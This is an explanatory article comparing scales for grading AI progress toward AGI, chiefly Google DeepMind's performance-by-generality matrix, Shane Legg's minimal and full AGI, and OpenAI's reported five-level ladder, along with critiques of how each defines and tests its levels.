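# Levels of AGI and other scales for grading AI progress

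## What are levels of AGI, and what did they replace?

Levels of AGI are scales for grading artificial intelligence (AI) systems by how close they come to human ability, or how far they exceed it. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which is roughly an AI system about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the best-known scale in 2023. It grades a system on both how well it performs and how broad its abilities are. News reports in 2024 attributed a five-level scale to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and several academics and institutes have proposed their own. Before these scales appeared, popular writing mostly used three terms: narrow, general and super.

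### Performance, generality and order

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), which sets out Google DeepMind's scale. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given performance. A system can have a great deal of one and very little of the other. Stockfish, a chess program, beats every human player but does nothing else, so it combines the highest possible performance with almost no generality. ChatGPT was nearly the reverse in September 2023. It would attempt almost any task a user could put into words, but Morris and colleagues rated it competent at only some, such as short essays and simple code.

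A level is one step on an ordinal scale, which puts steps in order without fixing the distance between them. For example, a menu might mark its dishes mild, medium and hot. A diner can tell that the hot curry is spicier than the medium one, but not how much spicier, or whether the jump from mild to medium is as large as the jump from medium to hot. Averaging the marks on three dishes would make no sense. Levels of AGI have the same limits. A system that moves from level 1 to level 2 has improved, but nobody can infer from the numbers that the next step will take as long or matter as much.

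### Narrow, general and super

The three-way division developed piecemeal. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. In 2005 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used the phrase for machine intelligence with the full human range, in contrast to narrow AI, which equals or beats people at specific tasks. His distinction was based on breadth of ability rather than consciousness.

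Morris and colleagues trace the term AGI to a 1997 article on military technologies by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently a few years after Gubrud, when Ben Goertzel, a researcher he had worked with, wanted to write a book about machines that can do many different things. Legg tells the story in Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). He meant the term to name a field of study, but people online soon began asking when AGI would arrive. They were using it to mean a kind of machine, which required a definition. Legg allows that it was perhaps a mistake not to supply one at the time. Goertzel's book came out in 2007 with the new term as its title and, according to an IBM explainer, contrasted AGI with what he called "narrow AI".

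The idea of superintelligence, the top category, is older than the division itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the idea to a much wider audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about intellects that greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. In January 2015 Tim Urban spread the division well beyond the field with a long two-part essay on his blog, Wait But Why. The essay drew on both Bostrom and Kurzweil and described three "calibers" of AI: artificial narrow intelligence, artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence (ASI).

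The division is right to separate how many tasks a system can do from how well it does them. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, outperforms the world's top scientists at that one task. Legg points out that such programs are advanced in some sense yet very narrow, so "advanced AI" was not a good name for what he wanted to discuss. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg, keeps this distinction and does not apply the label ASI to a system that is superhuman in only one domain.

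The language models of 2023 fit poorly into the three categories. They could draft a contract, write a program and explain a recipe, so they plainly were not narrow, but they often did these things badly and did not match skilled people at most of what they attempted. Anyone with only those categories had to call them AGI or treat them as narrow tools. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models already qualified as AGI, since generality is the property that counts. Morris and colleagues answered that generality has to come with a measure of performance, because a system that does mathematics unreliably has not yet mastered mathematics as one of its tasks. Their lowest grade for a general system, "Emerging AGI", covers systems that are broad but mediocre. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a forum post, adds a similar category,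 "baby AGI", for systems that solve novel problems well within the human range even if below its average.

This scheme also treats "general" as all or nothing, although breadth and skill both come in degrees, so each writer has to pick a cut-off and defend it. By September 2026 executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had claimed that AGI was here, and Legg called such declarations premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Legg himself once wrote that by AGI he meant better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus objects that this subtly changes the definition the two men had publicly discussed the year before, and that it moves the goalposts. Such disputes are partly about what machines can do and partly about where to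 set the cut-off, which no test result can settle.

Current models already beat people in many respects, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks to be superhuman at many of them from the start. Treating superintelligence as a separate category suggests instead that a system will first match people at everything and then become superintelligent in a separate step. Genewein and colleagues also describe a system that performs at expert level, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks. It would have a wider range than any individual, since no one is an expert in everything, but it would not beat specialists at their own work. They place this system between AGI and ASI, a position the old division has no word for.

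### Two refinements from Google DeepMind

Legg's remedy is to turn the middle term, AGI, into a range. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He chose this bar because a machine could pass a lower one and still fail at things anyone would expect of a person, while many people would fail a much higher one, although people are the standard example of general intelligence. He does not expect minimal AGI to revolutionise the world by itself, since the typical person is no Einstein or Mozart, but he regards it as a historical marker, the point at which machines join the same broad category as human minds. Full AGI comes when a machine can cover "the full spectrum of what's possible with human cognition", including inventing new physical theories and composing great symphonies. ASI lies beyond that, though Legg admits that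 every definition of it he has tried has had significant problems.

The distinction is useful because people had been using one term for two very different achievements. But Legg judged that every system in existence in December 2025 fell short of minimal AGI, the lowest of his three steps, so his scale cannot separate a weak chatbot of 2023 from a far stronger one two years later. He had to describe the shortfall in words instead, noting that the systems spoke about 150 languages but were poor at learning new skills over an extended period and unreliable at reasoning about images.

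The labels also mean different things in different texts. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay on AI policy, uses "full AGI" for a system at or above top expert level on essentially all human cognitive tasks, a standard no individual meets. In September 2026 Legg, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI, with Legg as managing editor. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that their opening essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. That definition is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI.

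The other refinement drops the idea of separate kinds. According to IT之家's *成本狂降至 100 万分之一*, the institute published an essay by Tim Genewein on 19 November 2026 about what comes after AGI. Mediafax's Romanian summary, *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență*, explains that Genewein starts from the premise that AI moves along a continuum, not towards a single threshold. On this view, superintelligence lies further along the same continuum as AGI, and systems could reach it gradually through a series of technical advances. Genewein lists four routes: larger models and more data, a change of technical paradigm, very large groups of cooperating AI agents, and AI that improves AI.

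Genewein estimates that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which he rounds down. He acknowledges that shortages of data, power or chips could slow any of these trends, but none of them has an obvious reason to stop when machines match people.

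The longer report by Genewein and colleagues, from June 2026, supplies a formal basis for the continuum. It rests on a measure of intelligence that Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, which in its usual form reads:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent being assessed, and μ ranges over every task that a computer could in principle set. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward on that task. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks carry more weight in the sum. Each agent gets a single score on a continuous scale with a theoretical maximum. AGI and ASI are two widely separated regions of that scale, and their precise borders hardly matter.

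Genewein and colleagues still say roughly where the regions lie. They place AGI at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts' technology because people with unlimited technology could always match ASI by building one and giving it the problem.

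This shows that superintelligence differs from lesser intelligence only in degree, but it does not help anyone grade a real system. No one can compute the score, because that would require computing K for every task, and Genewein and colleagues do not use it literally. They also grant that a measure can rise smoothly with computing power while a system's abilities remain uneven across tasks compared with a person's. Any border on a continuum is a convention, but reporting where a given model stands still requires drawing some.

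### The case for levels

Morris and colleagues argue for dividing AGI into several levels. Their precedent is the standard levels of driving automation, which they think made it possible to discuss self-driving cars clearly. They want to give researchers a common language for comparing models and assessing risks, and policymakers clear criteria.

Levels also let a developer report partial progress. If the only question is whether a system is AGI, the answer stays "no" even when the system improves from unskilled to competent on half of all tasks. Morris and colleagues suggest that developers list the levels a model reaches on different tasks in its model card, the document that describes the model to its users.

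The most persuasive argument in "Levels of AGI" is that people who disagree about whether AGI exists are partly talking about different levels of performance. The paper sorts rival definitions of AGI by the level each requires. The definition from Agüera y Arcas and Norvig belongs at the lowest level for general systems. Legg's belongs one level up, at the median of skilled adults. OpenAI's charter, which describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, fits best at the 99th percentile. Legg has found the same problem with forecasts. When one person expects AGI in three years and another in twenty, he questions them and often finds that they mean different things by the word. Sometimes he agrees with a person about what will happen and differs only over what to call it.

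Levels break one large argument about AGI into several smaller ones with clearer terms. How much this helps depends on whether people adopt the same levels and accept the same evidence that a system has reached one. *Keep the Future Human* and Legg already use "full AGI" for different levels. Morris and colleagues call their placement of existing systems approximate and say that an unambiguous one would need a standard benchmark, which they do not offer.

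### What to grade, against whom, and by what test

Anyone who draws up a scale must first decide what to grade. Marcus once proposed, among other tasks, that an AGI should be able to cook in any kitchen, which requires a robot body. Morris and colleagues require the ability to learn new tasks and to know when to ask for help, but not physical skills. OpenAI's charter uses economically valuable work as its measure, which may leave out abilities such as emotional intelligence. A scale can also grade either what a system could do or what it does in use, and these may differ because law or custom may prevent people from using a capable system.

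A system's grade can depend as much on the people it is compared with as on its own performance. Morris and colleagues measure competence in written English only against adults who are literate and fluent in it. A mediocre essay would score far higher against all adults, because so many of them do not write English. The standard must also specify which tools people may use. For example, it may be fair to compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids.

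Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, suggested testing an AI by giving it $100,000 and seeing whether it could make a million. Legg finds this too narrow, because a trading program might pass and be able to do nothing else, while plenty of people would fail. On the Google DeepMind podcast, he proposed a test in two phases. The system first attempts perhaps thousands of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure disqualifies it. If it passes, a team with full access to its inner workings gets a month or two to find any ordinary cognitive task that it cannot do. Morris and colleagues are more lenient. They don't name a pass mark but expect it to be very high and probably short of 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. Although Legg also co-wrote that paper, a system that fails a handful of everyday tasks could count as "Competent AGI" under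 the paper's rule and miss even minimal AGI under his own.

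## How do Google DeepMind's levels work?

Eight researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, released the first version of their paper on the levels in November 2023. They presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024 and revised it in September 2025. In this position paper, they argue for a way of classifying systems and report no experiments. They start from existing definitions of AGI, draw six principles from them, use those principles to build a table of levels, and then discuss the problem of testing a system against the table.

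### From nine definitions to six principles

Morris and colleagues review nine definitions of AGI or similar concepts, and find three of little use for measuring progress. In the Turing test, a person reads text and tries to tell whether a human or a machine wrote it. Modern language models pass some versions, but the test often measures only how easy people are to fool. Searle's strong AI requires a machine with a mind, and scientists have no agreed method for detecting one. Gubrud's 1997 definition requires a system that rivals the human brain in complexity and speed. Language models have become capable without learning as humans do, so resembling a brain does not seem necessary.

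Morris and colleagues keep something from each of the other six definitions. Legg and Goertzel's refers to cognitive tasks, so it does not require a robot, though it doesn't specify which tasks or which people to use. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan included the ability to learn new tasks in his. The definition in OpenAI's charter depends only on what a system accomplishes, measured by economic value. Marcus asked for reliability as well as flexibility, and named five tasks as a test, including understanding a novel and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Suleyman's "artificial capable intelligence" emphasises complex, multi-step work in the real world. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig put generality first.

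From this review Morris and colleagues derive six principles that any definition of AGI should satisfy:

1. It should concern capabilities, not processes. What a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for its effects. A system therefore need not reason as people do, or be conscious, to count as AGI. Morris and colleagues allow that definitions might one day include processes if researchers learn to read the inner workings of models well enough.
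2. It should cover both generality and performance. Some earlier definitions, such as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's, set no standard of quality.
3. It should require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Robots lag behind other AI systems, and Morris and colleagues treat physical skill as something that makes a system more general without being a precondition for AGI. They accept that a machine may need a body to learn some things about the world, in which case robotics would be part of the route to AGI. Metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, are a requirement because no developer can prepare a system in advance for every possible use.
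4. It should concern potential, not deployment. A successful demonstration is enough. If a system first had to replace a certain share of workers, the arrival of AGI would depend on laws, social attitudes and safety decisions as well as on the technology.
5. It should rest on tasks with ecological validity, the psychologists' term for how closely a test resembles real life. The tasks should be ones that people value for economic, social or artistic reasons. Benchmarks that a computer can score easily may miss such skills.
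6. It should describe the path to AGI, not a single endpoint. Morris and colleagues want each level to come with its own tests, its own risks and its own ways of working with the system. They expect job displacement to become a serious risk at the "Expert" level, for example, while errors in carrying out tasks become less of one. A separate table grades autonomy, from AI that people use as a tool to AI that acts as an independent agent.

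### The matrix

Following the second principle, the scale is a table with six levels of performance as rows and two categories of generality, narrow and general, as columns. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. The thresholds and examples below come from the 2025 revision.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems |
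|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software; compilers, which translate program code for a computer to run | Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small tasks online for pay |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs, such as SHRDLU (1971) | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini, in their 2023 versions |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant; IBM's Watson; detectors of toxic comments; PaLI, which answers questions about images; the best language models on some tasks, such as short essays and simple code | None |
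| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess); AlphaGo (the board game Go) | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures); AlphaZero (chess, shogi and Go); Stockfish (chess) | None; a system here would be artificial superintelligence |

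Levels 2 to 4 compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. A Competent system performs at least as well as 50% of those adults, an Expert system at least as well as 90%, and an Exceptional system at least as well as 99%. Level 1 instead covers systems described as "somewhat better" than unskilled people. A system that is far better than a beginner but worse than the median skilled adult also has to go in Level 1, although that description hardly fits it.

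Level 0 covers systems that are not AI, however well they perform. A calculator is at Level 0 even though it beats every human at arithmetic. Mechanical Turk is in the general column of Level 0 because the people who work through it, rather than its software, can do almost anything.

Level 5 is also hard to test for, because most cognitive tasks have no world champion. In chess, players are ranked and every game has a result, so anyone can check whether a program beats the world's best. For most other tasks, a tester has to recruit a sample of people, and in a sample of 100, only one person separates the 99th percentile from "better than all humans." Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind paper, that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability. A general system that beats everyone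 in the sample may therefore still fall short of Level 5.

Morris and colleagues expect a superintelligence to do a wider range of tasks than systems at lower levels, and to do them better. It might do things that people cannot, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. Any such ability counts as superhuman by definition because no human can match it.

### How Morris and colleagues place real systems

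A general system's level is the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks, so it can do better on some tasks without moving up. The leading chatbots of September 2023 were Competent at a few tasks but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. Morris and colleagues therefore classed them as Emerging AGI, but also as Competent narrow AI for the few tasks they did well. To become Competent AGI, they would have to reach the Competent standard on a much broader set of tasks.

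This rule keeps a few impressive results from deciding the grade, but a single label doesn't show where a system is strong. Morris and colleagues proposed that developers publish the mixture of levels. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposed measuring uneven abilities directly.

DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, shows how much a grade can depend on the person using the system. Morris and colleagues rate it Expert because it produces better images than most people can draw. They don't rate it Exceptional because it sometimes draws hands with the wrong number of fingers or fills signs with illegible text. But they say it may be only Competent in practice, since most users cannot write the prompts that produce its best images. As evidence, they cite user studies and PromptBase, a website where people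 skilled at writing prompts sell them.

This reasoning has two weak points. First, Level 3 requires a system to match the 90th percentile of *skilled* adults, which here should mean people who can draw. Drawing better than most people is a far lower bar, and Morris and colleagues do not report a comparison with illustrators. Second, two of their principles conflict in this example. The principle of grading potential implies that DALL-E 2 should get the grade it earns with an expert user, while the principle of realistic testing implies the grade it earns with an ordinary one. Morris and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should come close to performance in actual use, but they leave DALL-E 2 in the Expert row.

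AlphaFold beats the top scientists at its one task, so it is Superhuman Narrow AI. It outranks the 2023 chatbots by four levels of performance but can't write an essay or plan a holiday. A level number therefore means little without its column, because "Level 5" could refer to a program that has existed for years or to a superintelligence that nobody has built.

Morris and colleagues don't explain why they rank Deep Blue and AlphaGo one level below AlphaZero and Stockfish. The reason is probably that Deep Blue and AlphaGo lost individual games to the human champions they defeated, Garry Kasparov and Lee Sedol, so neither was strictly better than every person.

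### Where rival definitions fit

Morris and colleagues place five of the nine definitions on the scale: Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's at Emerging, the separate definitions by Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman at Competent, and the OpenAI charter's at Exceptional. They think Competent best matches most earlier ideas of AGI, and that rapid social change might begin at that level.

Two people who disagree about whether AGI existed in 2023 can both be right, because they may be referring to different levels. If one says it existed because chatbots could attempt almost anything in words, they are claiming that a system had reached Level 1. The other may deny it because no machine could outperform people at most paid work, which is a claim that none had reached Level 4.

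The match is only approximate, however, because definitions of AGI differ in more than the performance they require. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems, so a system could match the 99th percentile on most cognitive tasks and still not qualify if it needed constant supervision.

Placing Suleyman's proposal at Competent is harder to defend, because the median skilled investor could not pass his million-dollar test in the several months it allows. Competent is a much better fit for his broader idea of a system that can manage complex work in the real world.

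Legg's definition refers to what people can typically do, whereas Level 2 refers to the median person *with the relevant skill*. The two standards are nearly the same for everyday abilities such as reading or planning a journey, but very different for reading X-rays, because a typical person can't do it at all and Level 2 is based only on people who can.

### What changed in 2025

The visible change to the scale in the 2025 revision is the name of Level 4. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) called it "Virtuoso". In April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AGI, used "Exceptional" instead. Shah and colleagues explained only that the new word better captures the level of capability. Morris and colleagues adopted it that September for the same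 reason. The threshold stayed at the 99th percentile, so "Virtuoso AGI" and "Exceptional AGI" mean the same thing.

Shah and colleagues also used the scale to specify which systems their safety plan should cover, and they chose Level 4. The plan addresses systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence to later work. They say that no single level of capability marks the point where all harms begin, because different harms depend on different abilities.

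The example systems did not change. The 2025 table still lists ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and the first Gemini as its general systems, and the text still describes the state of the art in September 2023. Every general cell from Competent upward remains empty. Those empty cells record what Morris and colleagues thought of the systems of 2023, but a reader of the latest version can easily mistake them for a recent verdict.

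At least one careful paper has extended the original ratings to AI that Morris and colleagues had not graded. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) list "ChatGPT4.5" among the systems at Level 1 and say that AI of about 2024 had only reached Emerging AGI on this scale.

### What Morris and colleagues leave open

The scale defines how well a system must perform but not exactly how broad it must be. Morris and colleagues leave others to decide which tasks to include, how many of them a system must master, and whether any are compulsory. They offer no benchmark, partly because they think people from many organisations and disciplines should help design one.

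Morris and colleagues say a benchmark for the levels should cover language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, creativity and the ability to learn. Some tasks would be open-ended, so people would have to judge the results. Because nobody can list everything a general system might do, they want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Anyone could refute a claim that a system had reached a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot adequately perform. If a system kept passing, its remaining failures would eventually become so rare and specialised that they no longer mattered in practice. Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Legg, have since proposed ten mental faculties for such tests to cover, such as memory, reasoning and attention.

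The threshold for a Competent AGI is the 50th percentile of skilled adults, but what that means depends on the choice of tasks. If a benchmark contained only things that nearly every adult can do, such as following a recipe or summarising a letter, a Competent AGI would resemble an ordinary person. Adding hundreds of specialist tasks, such as reading X-rays, translating Finnish contracts and designing bridges, would require the system to match the median radiologist, translator and engineer, which no individual could do.

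The number of tasks to be mastered, the pass mark, matters just as much. In symbols, let g(p) be the share of tasks on which a system reaches the p-th percentile of skilled adults, and let c be the pass mark. The system then earns the highest level for which

g(p) ≥ c

For example, a system might reach the 50th percentile on 92 of 100 tasks, the 90th percentile on 60 and the 99th percentile on 20. These results make it Competent AGI if the pass mark is 90% of tasks, but Expert AGI if the pass mark is 60%.

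Morris and colleagues do not choose a value for c, and their wording supports two readings. They define a level by performance on "most" tasks, and at one point they say that a system that passes the majority of the benchmark has that level for practical purposes. Elsewhere they expect the pass mark to be a very high percentage. In the example above, 60 tasks out of 100 are a majority but not a very high percentage, so readers cannot tell from the wording alone whether the system is Competent or Expert.

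"Levels of AGI" also leaves unsettled which tasks are compulsory. Its third principle describes metacognitive abilities as prerequisites for generality, and the heading of the general column includes learning new skills. Yet in discussing how to test for AGI, Morris and colleagues ask whether metacognitive tasks must always be part of the requirement. The answer affects where they place the chatbots of 2023, which could pick up a pattern from examples in a conversation but did not retain it as a new skill afterwards. The chatbots belong in the general column if that counts as learning. But if learning is compulsory and a system has to keep what it learns, they could not be general systems at any level, even Emerging.

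### Is generality all or nothing?

Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind call the scale a valuable starting point but object to its having only two columns, narrow and general. They argue that generality comes in degrees, and that people need to know how general an AI agent is to forecast how it might affect the world. They propose a scale of generality with several steps instead.

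The matrix's narrow column groups together systems of very different breadth. AlphaFold performs one task and AlphaZero mastered three board games, yet both sit in the same cell. Morris and colleagues would also classify a car that can drive itself anywhere as narrow. A program that did everything an accountant does, at the 90th percentile, would presumably get the same Expert Narrow AI rating as Grammarly, which corrects writing, even though the program would threaten a whole profession.

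Morris and colleagues have a partial answer, because they define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and that range can be wider or narrower. They also say that physical skills would make a system more general, which implies that generality has degrees. Burnell and colleagues describe the scale as treating intelligence as "a continuous, multidimensional construct". Breadth also affects a system's level within the general column, since a system moves up by reaching a higher standard on more tasks.

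That is a better defense of the concept than of the labels. With a pass mark of 90%, a general system that is Competent at 10% of tasks and one that is Competent at 85% are both Emerging AGI. The second could do far more of the work that people now do, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want a scale to show that kind of difference. Developers could report the share next to the label, as in "Emerging AGI, Competent on 85% of tasks", without changing the matrix. But they would first need an agreed set of tasks to calculate the share.

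## What does OpenAI's five-level ladder measure?

Google DeepMind published a paper setting out its levels. OpenAI appears never to have published anything comparable about its scale, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from a single news article.

### What OpenAI said and what journalists added

OpenAI's leaders presented the five levels to staff at a company meeting on 9 July 2024. Bloomberg first reported the story two days later, in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward ‘Human-Level’ Problem Solving* (2024), and a company spokesperson confirmed the meeting. The South African technology site TechCentral republished the full article by Rachel Metz. According to Metz, executives and other senior leaders had drawn up the levels and considered them a work in progress. They planned to share the levels with investors and others outside the company, and might adjust them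 based on feedback from employees, investors and the board. They told staff that OpenAI was at Level 1 and close to Level 2.

Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document that defined each level in one line. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* repeated those definitions, and Metz's article described some of the levels more fully.

| Level | Definition in OpenAI's document | Description in Metz's article |
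|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | "AI with conversational language" | The AI of 2024, which can converse with people |
| 2: Reasoners | "human-level problem-solving" | Does basic problem-solving tasks as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3: Agents | "systems that can take actions" | Can spend several days taking actions for a user |
| 4: Innovators | "AI that can aid in invention" | Can come up with new innovations |
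| 5: Organizations | "AI that can do the work of an organization" | The same |

The two versions of Level 4 differ considerably, since helping an inventor is much easier than inventing. Other outlets added to such differences when they rewrote the definitions. The Decoder said that Innovators make new inventions themselves. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI outlines plan for AGI* describes Reasoners as solving problems "across a broad range of topics", a requirement that is not in the document. Dataconomy (2024) added the word "AGI" to the definition of Level 5 and said that such a system surpasses human performance across various tasks. Readers who saw the ladder in one of these tables could easily mistake the additions for OpenAI's own criteria.

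OpenAI publicly acknowledged the project on 23 July 2024, when it posted on X that it was developing levels to track AI progress and would share more soon, according to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024). There is no sign that it did, or that it ever formally revised or withdrew the ladder. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still spoke of "our five levels" in a Bloomberg interview that PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reported in January 2025. In 2026 the company's main public statements about its aims and progress used other terms. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new principles that OpenAI published that April, which give AGI less weight than its 2018 charter did.

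### What would count as passing each level?

A system reaches Level 1 of OpenAI's ladder if people can converse with it, even if its answers are poor. ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned users' typed sentences back into questions, arguably qualifies. AlphaFold cannot converse, so on a strict reading it is below the bottom of the ladder, although it has the highest performance rating on Google DeepMind's scale.

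Level 2 measures skill at solving problems. It comes closest to what Morris and colleagues call performance, because it compares a system with people. A tester could write a set of problems, give them to people with doctorates who have no calculators or reference books, and compare their scores with the system's. But the tester would first have to decide what "basic" means. A doctorate makes little difference if the problems are easy enough, and if they require specialist training, the result will depend on who sits the test, since a chemist may fail the physics questions. The ban on tools also favours a language model, which has already absorbed a great deal of reference material in training. Axios warned that "human-level problem solving" could prove as hard to specify as AGI.

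The document's definition of Level 3 is very easy to meet, since a program that sends a calendar invitation has taken an action. Metz's version adds a duration of several days, but how long a system runs is a poor guide to how hard its task is. A program that checks the price of a flight every hour and buys a ticket on the third day would meet that requirement, while an agent that finishes an accountant's week of work in forty minutes would not. A usable test would have to specify whether to count hours on the clock or the hours a skilled person would need, as well as a success rate and a limit on how often the user may step in to correct the agent.

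Level 4 depends on whether the output is new. AlphaFold would pass under the document's wording, because biologists use its predictions to develop drugs, and perhaps a good search engine would too. Under Metz's wording, the system has to produce the innovation itself, and someone must judge whether it is really new, whether it matters and how much of it came from the people involved. Patent offices employ trained examiners just to judge whether an invention is new, and people still challenge some of their decisions in court.

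Level 5 concerns the scale of the work, but organisations range from a bakery with four employees to a national health service. Many also do physical work, such as stacking shelves in a grocery store, and the ladder doesn't specify whether an AI system must do that too. Level 5 is therefore open to interpretation. In September 2026, for example, Altman told Axios (2026) that with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new model, "you can start and run a small business effectively", as if the owner had brilliant employees in every field. That could count as Level 5 for a very small organisation, but it could equally count as Level 3, since a person still runs the business and the model serves as a set of capable agents.

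### Can these be steps on one scale?

On Google DeepMind's scale, each percentile level includes the ones below it, since a system that outperforms 99% of skilled adults at a task must also outperform 50% of them. Meeting the description of one of OpenAI's levels doesn't guarantee meeting those below it. Many people who would fail a doctoral-level problem can carry out a project for days without supervision, so an AI system might be a reliable agent without being a Reasoner. Taxi companies and factories can run without anyone on staff who has a doctorate or invents anything, so an AI system might run a taxi company without being an Innovator. AlphaFold is arguably an Innovator, but it can't hold a conversation as a Chatbot can.

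OpenAI could handle such cases by requiring a system to pass every lower level before it can be placed at a higher one. The system that ran a taxi company but invented nothing would then stay at Level 3, and anyone who saw only the number would badly underestimate it. Five pass-or-fail tests allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations of results, but a cumulative ladder can represent only six of them, from no passes to all five.

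For this reason, the ladder is better understood as a list of five uses or achievements of AI than as five amounts of one thing. Numbering them implies that OpenAI knew what each would require and that they would arrive in that order. Even if that order proves correct, conversation, problem-solving, endurance, novelty and scale would still not be amounts of a single quantity.

Linking the ladder to "human-level" AI, the phrase in Bloomberg's headline, is also questionable. Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence: a mind like a person's but much faster, a large group of lesser minds that together outperform any existing intellect, and a mind that is simply much smarter. A Level 2 Reasoner that gave a doctoral graduate's answer in seconds would arguably be the first. The description of Level 5 resembles the second, and a Level 4 system whose inventions were beyond any person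 would be the third. On this view, the ladder passes human level well before the top, perhaps as early as Level 2.

The strength of this objection depends on how one interprets the definitions. People invent things too, so a machine that does the same need not be superhuman. Level 5 includes a system that could do the work of a small bakery, which would hardly be superintelligence. It also includes a system that could replace all the researchers in a large pharmaceutical company. That would come close to ASI as Genewein and colleagues describe it, which they compare with tens of thousands of coordinated experts.

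### Where is AGI on the ladder?

In *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, published in Fortune the day after Bloomberg's report, Goldman (2024) pointed out that the term AGI appears nowhere in the five levels, although OpenAI's stated mission is to build AGI that benefits humanity. The levels don't mention superintelligence either. Goldman asked whether AGI would arrive at Level 5, at Level 4, or at an unannounced Level 6.

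Journalists related the five levels to AGI in different ways. The Decoder equated AGI with Level 5, and Quartz implied the same when it described OpenAI as four steps away from human-level AI. Metz called Agents the third tier "on the way to AGI", which implies that AGI is above Level 3. Axios referred to all five as levels of AGI.

Altman has described AGI in ways that fit different levels of the ladder. In the January 2025 interview he said that some people would call each of the five levels AGI. His own rough test, as quoted by a reader in engine's forum thread *Interview With OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2025), was whether a system can do what very skilled people in important jobs can do. That sounds like Level 2 or 3 with a higher standard of performance. By August 2026 his description was closer to Level 4. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general y por qué Sam Altman asegura*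 (2026), which summarises his interview with TIME, reports that he considered the ability to invent new things especially close to what he means by AGI. In the same interview Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, estimated that the company was about 80% of the way there, which Infobae calls an internal estimate and not a scientific measurement. Reaching four of the five levels would not mean being 80% of the way to AGI, because the ladder ranks the levels without measuring the distances between them.

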